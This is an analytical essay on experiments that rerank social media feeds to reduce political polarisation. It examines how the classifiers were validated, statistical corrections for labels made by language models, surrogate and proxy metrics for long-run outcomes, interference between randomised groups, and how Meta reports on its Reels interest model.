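*Uprank Bridging* moves posts and comments up if Perspective API's classifiers detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and respect. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moves down posts and comments that contain insults, threats or moral outrage. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a post in which a well-known conservative praises a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model predicts both Democrats and Republicans will value. *Add News* inserts posts from 95 news outlets, matched to topics in the user's feed.

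The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation. It combines how much more warmly users feel toward their own party's voters than the other party's, and how much more comfortable they would be having friends from their own party. Another index covers experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something "bad for the world". The table gives both indices in standard deviations, followed by the change in minutes of use per day on each platform. Bold marks a p-value below 0.05.

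| Ranker | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
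| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

The pooled effect on polarisation is very small. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. A randomly chosen treated user would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen control user about 51% of the time. The thermometer result, with a p-value of about 0.06, is also less certain than the result for the whole index.

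Stray and colleagues call their 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 1.5 degrees are a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party, while the 2.1 degrees are a change in warmth toward the other party alone. About half of the change in Stray and colleagues' index came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, so warmth toward the other party may have risen by only about 0.7 degrees.

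The rankers can't be put in a reliable order, because even the difference between the best and worst could easily be due to chance. Each ranker's estimated effect on polarisation has a standard error of 0.017 to 0.019, so the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05, which is larger than any of the five estimates. If the researchers had corrected for testing five rankers, *Add News* would have stayed close to the 0.05 significance threshold and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* would not have been significant. The three results that weren't significant don't show that those rankers failed.

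Users' reported experiences worsened, mainly because of *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's preconceptions may be unpleasant, and that inserted posts may displace ones that users value. *Add News* had the largest estimated benefit for polarisation but also worsened experiences the most, so a platform would have to choose between less polarisation and better user experiences.

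The pooled changes in use look large, at roughly 7% of the time people spent on Facebook and 11% on X and Reddit. However, they match the paper's separate estimates for the two bridging rankers almost to the third decimal place, even though *Diverse Approval* had a very different effect. A simple average of the five rankers' effects on X would be +0.13 minutes, not the pooled +0.32. One possible explanation is that the statistical model compares users at the same stage of the experiment on the same date, and most of the control group can be matched this way only with the two bridging rankers, which started a month before the others. The separate results are therefore a better guide to changes in use than the pooled ones.

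Across all five rankers, the researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. *Add News*, which was designed to increase knowledge, did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from altered ones. Trust in people in general rose by a reported 1.7 points out of 100.

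### How well was each classifier tested?

The experiments depended on very different amounts of validation.

| System | What a model decides | Reported test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X experiment, political filter | Whether a post is political | F1 of 0.91 on 300 posts with human labels |
| X experiment, hostility score | Which of eight attitudes a post expresses | Earlier test by Jia and colleagues, with different prompts |
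| The two bridging rankers | Whether text is compassionate, insulting and so on | AUC of 0.86 to 0.97 on comments, for most of the qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Whether a post is surprising and of good quality | Team members labelled posts to choose the cutoffs; no agreement figure |
| Diverse Approval, civic classifier | Whether a post is about politics or social issues | F1 of 0.73 on held-out posts from X |
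| Diverse Approval, bridging scorer | Whether both parties would value a post | No systematic validation |
| Add News | Which news posts match a user's interests | None; two rating services supplied the list of reliable outlets |

The bridging scorer in *Diverse Approval* is the clearest gap in validation. GPT-4o-mini rated each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both. The obvious check is to ask Republicans and Democrats to rate the same posts. If five people from each party rated each of 300 posts at 25 cents per rating, this would cost $750, compared with the more than $400,000 the challenge spent on recruitment.

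The civic classifier decided which posts *Diverse Approval* would replace. Its accuracy of 0.893 and F1 of 0.73 imply that, in every 1,000 posts, it correctly identified about 145 civic posts and made 107 mistakes. If the mistakes were evenly split between missed civic posts and posts wrongly labelled civic, there were about 53 of each, and about one in four of the posts it picked for replacement were not civic. A user could lose a friend's holiday story and get a senator's post instead. This might help explain why people spent less time on X with this ranker, but nobody has tested that.

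The classifier that flagged posts in the X experiment had better evidence to support it, but that evidence came from a somewhat different classifier by Jia and colleagues. They had asked the model for a rating from 1 to 3 and told it to look for emotion or exaggeration. Piccardi and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, put up to ten posts in one prompt, and left out the instruction about emotion. A post mourning the victims of a shooting is therefore less likely to count as hostile, but a post that takes a stance on a controversial issue could still be marked yes for biased evaluation of facts.

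The threshold of four yeses also affects what the classifier measures. In the participants' feeds, the eight attitudes fell into groups that tended to occur together. One group was support for undemocratic practices, for undemocratic candidates and for partisan violence. A post that expresses only these three attitudes gets three yeses, so the server would not flag it. Another group contained partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts, and a post that expresses all four reaches the threshold. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence about partisan hostility than about calm proposals to undermine democracy.

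The 91% drop in flagged posts is also uncertain, because the same classifier chose which posts to move and counted the ones that were left. If it recognised only 70% of the posts that people would have flagged, users would have seen about 64% fewer of them. Measuring the true reduction would require new human labels for posts from both feeds.

### Wrong theory or faulty classifier?

The estimated effect of *Diverse Approval* on polarisation was −0.011, with a 95% interval from about −0.046 to 0.024. This could mean that posts valued by both parties do little to reduce polarisation, or that GPT-4o-mini is bad at finding them.

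Suppose posts that appeal to both parties reduce polarisation, and posts the model wrongly selects have no effect. The table shows what the same result would imply about the theory, depending on the share of inserted posts that people from both parties would actually value.

| Share of inserted posts that both parties value | Implied effect if all of them did | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
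| 50% | −0.022 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| 20% | −0.055 | −0.23 to 0.12 |

If the share were 100%, the theory would look weak. If it were 20%, *Diverse Approval* with a perfect classifier might have worked better than any ranker in the experiment. More participants would narrow the intervals but would not show which row applies. Finding that out requires people to rate a sample of the inserted posts.

This ranker would also have suited a comparison with human labels. It drew all its posts from one pool shared by all users, so people from both parties could have rated the pool each day and chosen the posts for an extra group of users. As in the experiments by Jia and colleagues, if only the human-chosen posts had a benefit, that would suggest the classifier was faulty. If neither set of posts had an effect, that would count more against the theory, provided the groups were large enough to detect one.

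Measuring an intermediate step can also help. *Challenging Stereotypes* was designed to use surprising posts to correct people's exaggerated beliefs about the other party. The survey's closest measure of such a belief was how much support for violence people attributed to the other side, which rose slightly if it changed at all (0.072 standard deviations, p < 0.1). Perhaps the posts didn't challenge stereotypes, or perhaps readers saw the challenge and weren't persuaded. Asking readers whether a post had surprised them would distinguish between these explanations.

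Software faults could also cause a weak result. The program that rated new posts for *Challenging Stereotypes* failed around 12 January 2025, during the final survey, and the ranker served older posts until 28 January. The program that collected Facebook posts for *Add News* stopped around the week of 29 October, when the pre-election survey began. *Diverse Approval* at first did nothing for people who visited twitter.com instead of x.com.

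Successful rankers are hard to interpret as well, because reducing hostile posts also reduces political content. We estimate from the X experiment's figures that moving 91% of flagged posts out of sight cut the political share of the feed from about 32% to about 25%. People may have felt warmer toward the other party partly because they were reminded of it less often. If so, a classifier that picked political posts at random might have had some of the same effect.

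The rankers based on Perspective API moved posts by an average of 30% of the feed's length, or about 15 places in a batch of 50, so they replaced much of the platform's engagement-based order. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, sorting posts by date reduced animosity about as much as downranking hostile ones did. Some of the benefit of *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* might therefore come simply from departing from the platform's order.

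Additional groups of users could test these explanations:

| Change made for the additional group | What it would help to separate |
| --- | --- |
| Move the same number of political posts down, chosen at random | Less hostility from less politics |
| Shuffle posts at random by the same average distance | The classifier's choices from any new order |
| Insert the same number of posts, chosen at random from the same sources | The classifier's choices from the sources |

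The last comparison would also improve the experiment that increased hostility on X. Its treated participants saw posts taken from other people's feeds, while its control group saw no added posts. Inserting political posts that the classifier had not flagged would have isolated the effect of the hostility.

*Add News* shows that a good outcome can be weak evidence about a classifier. Its estimated effect on polarisation was the largest of the five, but it relied less than the others on a model's judgement of what a post expresses. Journalists and analysts at the rating services had already chosen the outlets, and a model only matched topics. Stray and colleagues could test whether the model's topic matching made any difference by replacing it with random selection from the same outlets.

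### Earlier experiments that found no effect

The results look surprising compared with those from experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta separately tested a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources and the removal of political ads. Stray and colleagues say all four experiments found no effect on polarisation. They say the same of a 2026 study by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, which switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

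Piccardi and colleagues think such changes are too diffuse. Showing less of a like-minded source removes its calm arguments as well as its insults. Selecting hostile posts by their text tests more directly whether hostility matters. This is a plausible explanation for their result, but it doesn't explain why *Add News*, which left hostile posts in the feed, had about the same effect as the ranker that pushed them down.

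The effects may also be too small for the earlier studies to have detected. An experiment can rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and still be consistent with one of 0.027. The two sets of results contradict each other only if the earlier confidence intervals exclude the effect sizes found later.

The platform could matter too. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the reranking started, the estimated effect on polarisation shrank from −0.027 to −0.015 and was no longer significant. The standard error was 0.016, so reranking Facebook and Reddit could still have an effect. But the evidence for a benefit is clearest among people who use X, and the 2020 experiments didn't include X.

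In an earlier extension experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users. Stray and colleagues cite the result as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement, but their own results are more mixed. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced time on Facebook by about 7% but increased time on X by about 16%. Hiding posts leaves people with less to read, while reranking shows them other posts first, so the two methods could affect use differently even if they targeted the same posts.

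Data in the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues give another reason to expect mixed results. Before the reranking, participants liked 5.2% of the political posts the classifier had not flagged, compared with 4.6% of the flagged ones. Both kinds of political post got more likes than the rest of the feed. A platform that ranks by predicted likes could therefore amplify hostile posts mainly because they are political, and might lose few likes by replacing them with calmer political posts.

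### Who stayed, and how much of their feeds changed

Both experiments worked only on computers. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through its website. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and could not change what those people saw on their phones. In that study, the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day on the three platforms combined. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so for many of them the rankers changed only a small part of what they saw.

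Stray and colleagues argue that reranking feeds on phones as well would increase the effect, which seems likely if people respond to posts the same way on both devices. But the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of posts reranked. Someone who has already seen 20 calmer posts on a laptop may gain little from another 200 on a phone, and an unpleasant ranker might drive people away faster if they couldn't avoid it by switching devices.

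The challenge also lost many participants. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and provided the survey data needed for the main sample. The survey before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the final one, in January 2025, drew 3,739. Only 53% of the people who had kept the extension for a week answered at least one of these two surveys. The losses in the first week can't have biased the comparison between groups, because reranking began only after a user had been enrolled for at least two weeks. But they limit whom the results describe, since people who keep a researcher's extension for months may not resemble other users.

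Later losses are more of a concern. The researchers found that treated and control users completed surveys at nearly the same rate, and that similar kinds of people completed them in both groups. These checks are reassuring, but they can't detect dropout caused by a reaction that nobody measured. Suppose that a ranker annoyed one treated user in 20, widened that person's gap between the parties by 30 degrees and led them to ignore the final survey. If the same number of control users skipped it for unrelated reasons, the completion rates would match, but the average gap among the remaining treated users would be about 1.5 degrees too small, an error as large as the whole reported effect on the thermometer.

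There is no evidence that this happened, and it would take an unusually strong reaction. But with effects this small, even modest selective dropout matters. Stray and colleagues think better communication would help, because many people seemed confused about when they would get paid. They suggest monthly emails confirming people's enrolment and giving the date of the next survey and payment.

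## How can effects be estimated when the measured outcome is itself a proxy?

The 91% drop in hostile posts in the experiment on X was measured with the same classifier that moved those posts. Such a measurement can be far off. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, 100 are hostile. A classifier flags 100 posts, of which 70 are hostile, and the platform removes every flagged post. The classifier's count of hostile posts falls by 100%, from 100 to 0, while the actual number falls by 70%, from 100 to 30.

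| | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts in the feed | 1,000 | 900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Actually hostile | 100 (10%) | 30 (3.3%) |

Hostility falls from 10% to zero as measured by the classifier, but the actual rate falls only to 3.3%. Readers also lose 30 harmless posts, and their removal is wrongly counted as part of the reduction in hostility.

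Before the removal, the classifier's count is exactly right, because the 30 posts it wrongly flags offset the 30 it misses. The removal takes out all the wrongly flagged posts but none of the missed ones. A control group doesn't solve this, because the count is wrong only for the treated feed.

However, the same classifier underestimates the effect of a ranking change that doesn't use it. Suppose that sorting by date cuts the share of hostile posts from 10% to 5%, and that the classifier catches 70% of hostile posts and wrongly flags one harmless post in 30. It would flag 0.7 × 5% + 95% / 30 = 6.7% of posts, down from 10%, so the 5-point drop would be measured as 3.3 points. A platform that used this classifier to compare the two changes would conclude that removing flagged posts is three times as effective as sorting by date, when the true ratio is 4 to 3.

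An error in measured exposure also distorts predictions. In the X experiment, warmth toward the other party rose by 2.1 degrees. If warmth rises in proportion to the hostile posts removed, the measured 91% drop in exposure implies that removing all of them would raise warmth by 2.3 degrees. If the true drop was 64%, as in the earlier calculation, removing all of them would raise it by 3.3 degrees.

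### Correcting the count with a random sample

People can check a feed like the treated one by labelling 300 randomly chosen posts from it. They would expect to find about ten hostile posts. That would give an estimate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 6%, which is enough to reject the classifier's estimate of zero.

Labels alone give an unbiased but noisy estimate, while the classifier's scores cover every post but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

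estimate = average score of all posts − average of (score − human label) on the labelled posts

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of 100,000 posts. People label a random 1,000 and find that it wrongly flagged 40 of them and missed 20 hostile ones. Its average error is (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 10% − 2% = 8%. With n labelled posts and N posts in all, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the scores / N)

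In this example, the interval extends 1.96 × √(0.0596 / 1,000 + 0.09 / 100,000), or 1.5 percentage points, either way. The 1,000 labels alone would give 1.7 points, so adding the classifier narrows the interval about as much as 220 extra labels would. The gain is small because the classifier made 60 mistakes on a sample with only 80 hostile posts. A worse classifier would make the interval wider than using labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the classifier's weight between 0 (labels alone) and 1 (the formula above). Here the best weight is about 0.57, which narrows the interval to 1.3 points either way, about as much as nearly 700 extra labels would.

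The method makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same distribution and that the developers didn't train or tune the classifier on these labels. Labels from July therefore can't safely correct scores from October, and labels from a control feed can't correct scores from a treated one. In the feed with 1,000 posts, for example, the right correction is zero before the removal and 3.3 points after it.

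The classifier's flags also provide no information about the treated feed, because every post left in it is unflagged, so the corrected estimate is just the average of the human labels. Keeping the classifier's probabilities would help, since a remaining post with a probability of 0.45 is more likely to be hostile than one with 0.01. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, for language models, keeping probabilities rather than only the most likely label can materially affect the precision of estimates corrected in this way.

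### Choosing which posts people label

A purely random sample spends most of its labels on harmless posts. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow researchers to label some kinds of post more often than others, as long as they know each post's chance of selection. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every post an adjusted label:

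adjusted label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a model's prediction of the human label, π is the post's chance of selection, R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and Y is their label. For an unlabelled post, the adjusted label is the prediction. For a labelled post, the formula scales up the prediction's error to account for similar posts that nobody labelled.

Suppose people label half of the flagged posts and a tenth of the others in the 1,000-post feed. The model predicts a 70% chance of hostility for flagged posts and 2% for the rest.

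| | π | g | Adjusted label if unlabelled | If labelled hostile | If labelled harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 flagged posts | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.30 | −0.70 |
| 900 other posts | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 9.82 | −0.18 |

People label 50 of the flagged posts and find 35 hostile, then label 90 of the other posts and find 3 hostile. The adjusted labels add up to 70 for the flagged posts and 30 for the rest. Together they give the true total of 100, even though the model's 2% was too low.

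Researchers can use adjusted labels as the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether hostility differs between two feeds after accounting for topic, although a single post's adjusted label, such as 9.82, is not meaningful on its own. Egami and colleagues train the prediction model on some of the labelled documents and apply it to others, so no document's own label influences its prediction.

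The estimates are then valid in large samples no matter how biased the model is, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human annotation. A developer who labels only flagged posts breaks this condition, and no formula can recover the 30 hostile posts the classifier missed. The whole collection must also exist when sampling begins, so a live feed needs a new sample for each period. The human labels must be correct too, because the method uses them to correct the model's errors.

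Ignoring the errors can make estimates misleading even when the model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used a language model to estimate how common certain qualities were in existing datasets. For toxicity, the model was 57% accurate, and its estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 35 percentage points.

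With 100 human labels, the correction removed that bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3. Correction makes a bad classifier safe to use, but the classifier may add little to the human labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that researchers have no formula to predict when these methods will beat collecting more expert labels.

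### How often model-made labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how often uncorrected labels mislead researchers. They ran 18 language models, with several prompts each, on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that tweets mentioning Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem.

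| Error, compared with the human labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| **Overall risk** | **31%** | **50%** | **53%** |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three errors, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, reached a wrong conclusion about a third of the time, but it reversed the direction of a real difference in only 4% of cases. Even when it correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still had a 16% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion.

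These figures probably overstate the harm in one respect, because a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's counts as an error, though the two results are nearly the same. A second team of human annotators would also flip some results near the threshold. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, which presumably made the models' task easier. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so error rates may be lower for current ones.

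Researchers could also mislead on purpose. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, they could have found a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. Someone testing a new ranking could do the same by trying five hostility prompts and reporting only the one that shows the largest drop. Committing to one model, prompt and threshold before the experiment prevents this.

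Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought the false positive rate down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with Egami and colleagues, because a valid confidence interval based on a few hundred labels is wide and so often includes zero.

Classifier labels can also serve as the explanatory variable instead of the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw a higher share of posts with partisan animosity felt colder toward the other party at the end of the study. In this case, random labelling errors typically make a relationship look weaker than it is, and Egami and colleagues' method was not designed to correct this. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses at least three imperfect labels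 per item and no trusted ones. That would save money, but without trusted labels, an error that all the models share can't be distinguished from a correct label.

### Short-run measures of slow effects

People can label a post today, but they can't yet observe whether a user will still be on the platform in a year, so platforms use surrogate outcomes, such as visits in the first week. The standard condition for a surrogate is that once it is known, knowing which treatment a person received adds nothing to the prediction of the long-run outcome. This requires that the treatment's whole effect run through the surrogate and that no unmeasured cause affect both the surrogate and the outcome. A surrogate can predict the long-run outcome well without meeting these requirements.

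Suppose that a new ranking promotes arguments. People come back more often to answer their critics, but they also grow tired of the platform.

| | Old ranking: share of users | Old ranking: still active after a year | New ranking: share of users | New ranking: still active after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent visitors in week one | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Other users | 50% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
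| **Everyone** | | **60%** | | **56%** |

Frequent visitors are twice as likely to stay under either ranking, so visits are a good predictor of retention. An analyst who applied the old retention rates to the new mix of users would predict retention of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%, but it falls to 56%. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment raises a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

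The prediction can fail even if the ranking affects retention only through visits. If people with many friends on the platform visit more and stay longer, part of the gap between 80% and 40% is due to their friends. Extra visits prompted by a new ranking would then raise retention less than predicted.

Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index in 2019 to make the standard condition more plausible. Analysts use past data to build a model that predicts the long-run outcome from many short-run measures, such as visits, survey answers and hidden posts. They then predict the outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups' average predictions. With more measures, the treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome that the index would miss. If survey answers in the example had recorded people's growing irritation, the index might have predicted the decline. *Nonparametric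 Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unmeasured common causes can still lead such an index to overestimate long-run effects.

A company can check a surrogate index by waiting to observe the long-term outcome it predicts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with subscribers' actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the index gave treatment effects indistinguishable from those on actual revenue. By contrast, using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to treat did not detectably improve on existing practice. This is good evidence for the index in that business, but data on past subscribers can't show how people will react to a new kind of feed.

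### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large platforms run many randomised experiments and eventually learn the long-run results of some. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use such an archive instead of assumptions about causes. They judge a short-run metric by how well its measured effect in a new experiment would track the true long-run effect:

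proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-run outcome. Noise is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's measured effect, and signal is the variance of its true effects between experiments. Larger experiments have less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, as two invented metrics show:

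| | r | Noise / signal, small experiment | Quality | Noise / signal, ten times as many users | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction survey | 0.9 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Time spent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Time spent is the better guide in the small experiment, and the survey is better in the large one. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found the same tension in practice, with proxies that were more sensitive in the short run being worse at detecting long-run changes. Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies into one, giving little extra weight to a metric that mostly repeats another. They tested the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system.

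The method assumes that a new experiment resembles past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If past experiments mostly changed the number of ads, they provide little evidence about the effects of penalizing hostile posts.

Past experiments, like the classifier that counted its own removals, can mislead because their measurements share errors. Each experiment measures the effects on the proxy and on the outcome in the same users. If the treated group happens to contain more engaged users, visits and retention will both look higher even if the treatment did nothing. Several companies subtract an estimate of this shared error before they choose a proxy.

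Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that subtracting the covariance due to shared error can lead to worse choices between proxies. In one of the paper's examples, two proxies' measured effects have covariances of 2.0 and 1.2 with the long-run effect, of which shared error contributes 1.0 and 0.4. Subtracting these contributions leaves 1.0 and 0.8. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so telling the proxies apart as reliably would take 16 times as many experiments.

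Provenzano studied 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the online retailer Zalando. In simulations based on them, leaving in the shared error ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. This result depends on better proxies having larger shared error, as they did in this archive. Clickbait could reverse that pattern, because people who click more may also be more loyal, while clickbait raises clicks and drives people away. A feed ranked by engagement seems more prone to this reversal than a shop, so platforms would need to check their own data before relying on the conclusion.

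Researchers can check a proxy by randomly splitting each experiment's users and measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the long-run effect in the other, so that the errors in the two estimates are independent. When Provenzano used the same customers to make decisions and to score them, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method more than doubled, from 0.25 to 0.56.

Some experiments are large enough to measure the long-run outcome directly, but the effect on that outcome may conflict with the effect on the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weight for each from past experiments, so that a company can use both, and reports better decisions in simulations.

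### What randomising users leaves out

Even a perfectly measured outcome can mislead if the treatment also affects the control group. Suppose everyone sees 100 hostile posts a week and a new ranking hides 40% of the hostile posts available. People who see fewer hostile posts also write fewer, so giving everyone the new ranking would reduce the number available to rank by 10%.

| | Hostile posts seen with old ranking | With new ranking | Difference |
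| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few thousand users treated | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Half of all users treated | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| All users treated, compared with none | 100 | 54 | 46 |

Both experiments underestimate the effect of a full launch. In the larger one, control users benefit from their treated friends' calmer posts, so comparing the two groups misses part of the effect. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't estimate such platform-wide effects. They cite evidence that less polarised users like and share posts that are less polarising, which would add to the benefit of a full launch.

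The groups can also affect each other through the ranking model. If one model is trained on both groups' behaviour, its data contains fewer replies to insults because treated users see fewer insults. It may then predict fewer replies for control users too, and rank insults lower in their feeds. Training a separate model on each group's data prevents this. However, a treatment model trained on 1% of users may be worse simply because it has less data, so the control model should also be trained on only 1%.

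A cluster experiment assigns whole communities, such as cities or countries, to one ranking, so most of a user's friends and most of a local author's readers get the same ranking. Its estimates are less precise because people in one community resemble each other. If clusters have m people and the correlation between members of a cluster is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, like the one Stray and colleagues found on polarisation, would take about 43,000 people if researchers randomised individuals and did not use their earlier answers. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, it would take about 470,000. Posts that cross between clusters would still dilute the effect.

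Authors rarely notice an experiment that randomises readers. If the new ranking cuts views of an author's insults by 60% among 1% of readers, total views of those insults fall by only 0.6%. An author-side experiment instead randomises authors and downranks the treated authors' hostile posts for every reader. Researchers can then test whether those authors start to write differently.

This design has its own form of interference because authors compete for views. Suppose insults by treated authors drop from 100 views to 40, and insults by an equally large control group pick up half of the lost views, rising from 100 to 130. The experiment shows a gap of 90 views, although the treated authors lost only 60, and the control authors now have more reason to insult people than before. Treating only a small share of authors makes this bias negligible, because the displaced views are spread over many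 control authors, but it also means that few authors see their rivals change their behavior.

To measure slow effects on readers, such as changes in habits, a platform can launch a new ranking but keep a random 1% of users on the old one for a year or more as a long-term holdout. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and they suspect that their six-month experiment was long enough to measure the settled effect. Dropout is also a concern, since surveys after a year reach only the people who stayed.

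A holdout doesn't preserve the old platform, though, because authors can change what they write in response to the new ranking, and users in the holdout see those posts too. Suppose 10% of the posts people saw before the launch were hostile. A year later, the figure is 4% for most users and 6% for those still on the old ranking. The holdout comparison gives an effect of 2 percentage points, but the total drop is 6. Some of the other 4 points may come from authors' response to the ranking and some from a calmer year in politics. Launching the ranking in some countries a year earlier than in others would help separate the two.

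## How do platforms validate the classifiers they deploy, and what can outsiders check?

A platform can run most of these tests at a scale academic researchers can't match, surveying thousands of users a day and trying a new ranking on millions. Outsiders depend mainly on what the company chooses to publish. One of the more detailed recent accounts is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a classifier for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

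### Meta's model of users' interests

Meta asks users in a random sample of viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and uses them to train a small model that predicts the probability that a user would be satisfied with a video. The model's inputs include the predictions that Facebook's main ranking model already makes about the user and the video.

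This design suits sparse data. A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large model, but they may be enough to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a "yes". The drawback is that the interest model's inputs change whenever Meta retrains the main model, so the interest model needs a new test even if it hasn't changed itself.

Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds. Suppose it shows the survey to 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones. Forty frequent users answer, 24 of them favourably, and ten occasional users answer, three favourably. The raw share of favourable answers is 27 out of 50, or 54%. If each occasional user's answer counts four times, because occasional users responded at a quarter of the rate, the share falls to 36 out of 80, or 45%.

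In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of this method that Meta used on an unnamed platform. They estimated each user's chance of answering from characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, then chose weights that made the respondents resemble users in general. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic. Weighting still can't correct for nonresponse caused by the video itself.

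Meta tested the interest model against users' answers and compared it with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests:

| | Old rules | Interest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta doesn't give the share of videos that users said matched their interests, but both columns imply about 39%, or about 393 in every 1,000 videos. Of those 1,000, the old rules would have picked about 369 as matches and been right about 178 of them, while the interest model would have picked about 411 and been right about 260.

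By this calculation, the old rules were slightly less accurate than always predicting no match, which would be right 61% of the time. The interest model is a clear improvement, but users would still reject more than a third of the videos it picks, and it misses a third of the videos they would accept.

Social Media Today reported that Meta had raised the alignment of its recommendations with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. But 48.3% is the precision of the old rules, while the only figure above 70% in Meta's post is the accuracy of the new model. Precision rose by 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12. Both metrics describe predictions about videos that users had already seen, so neither measures the share of videos in people's feeds that match their interests.

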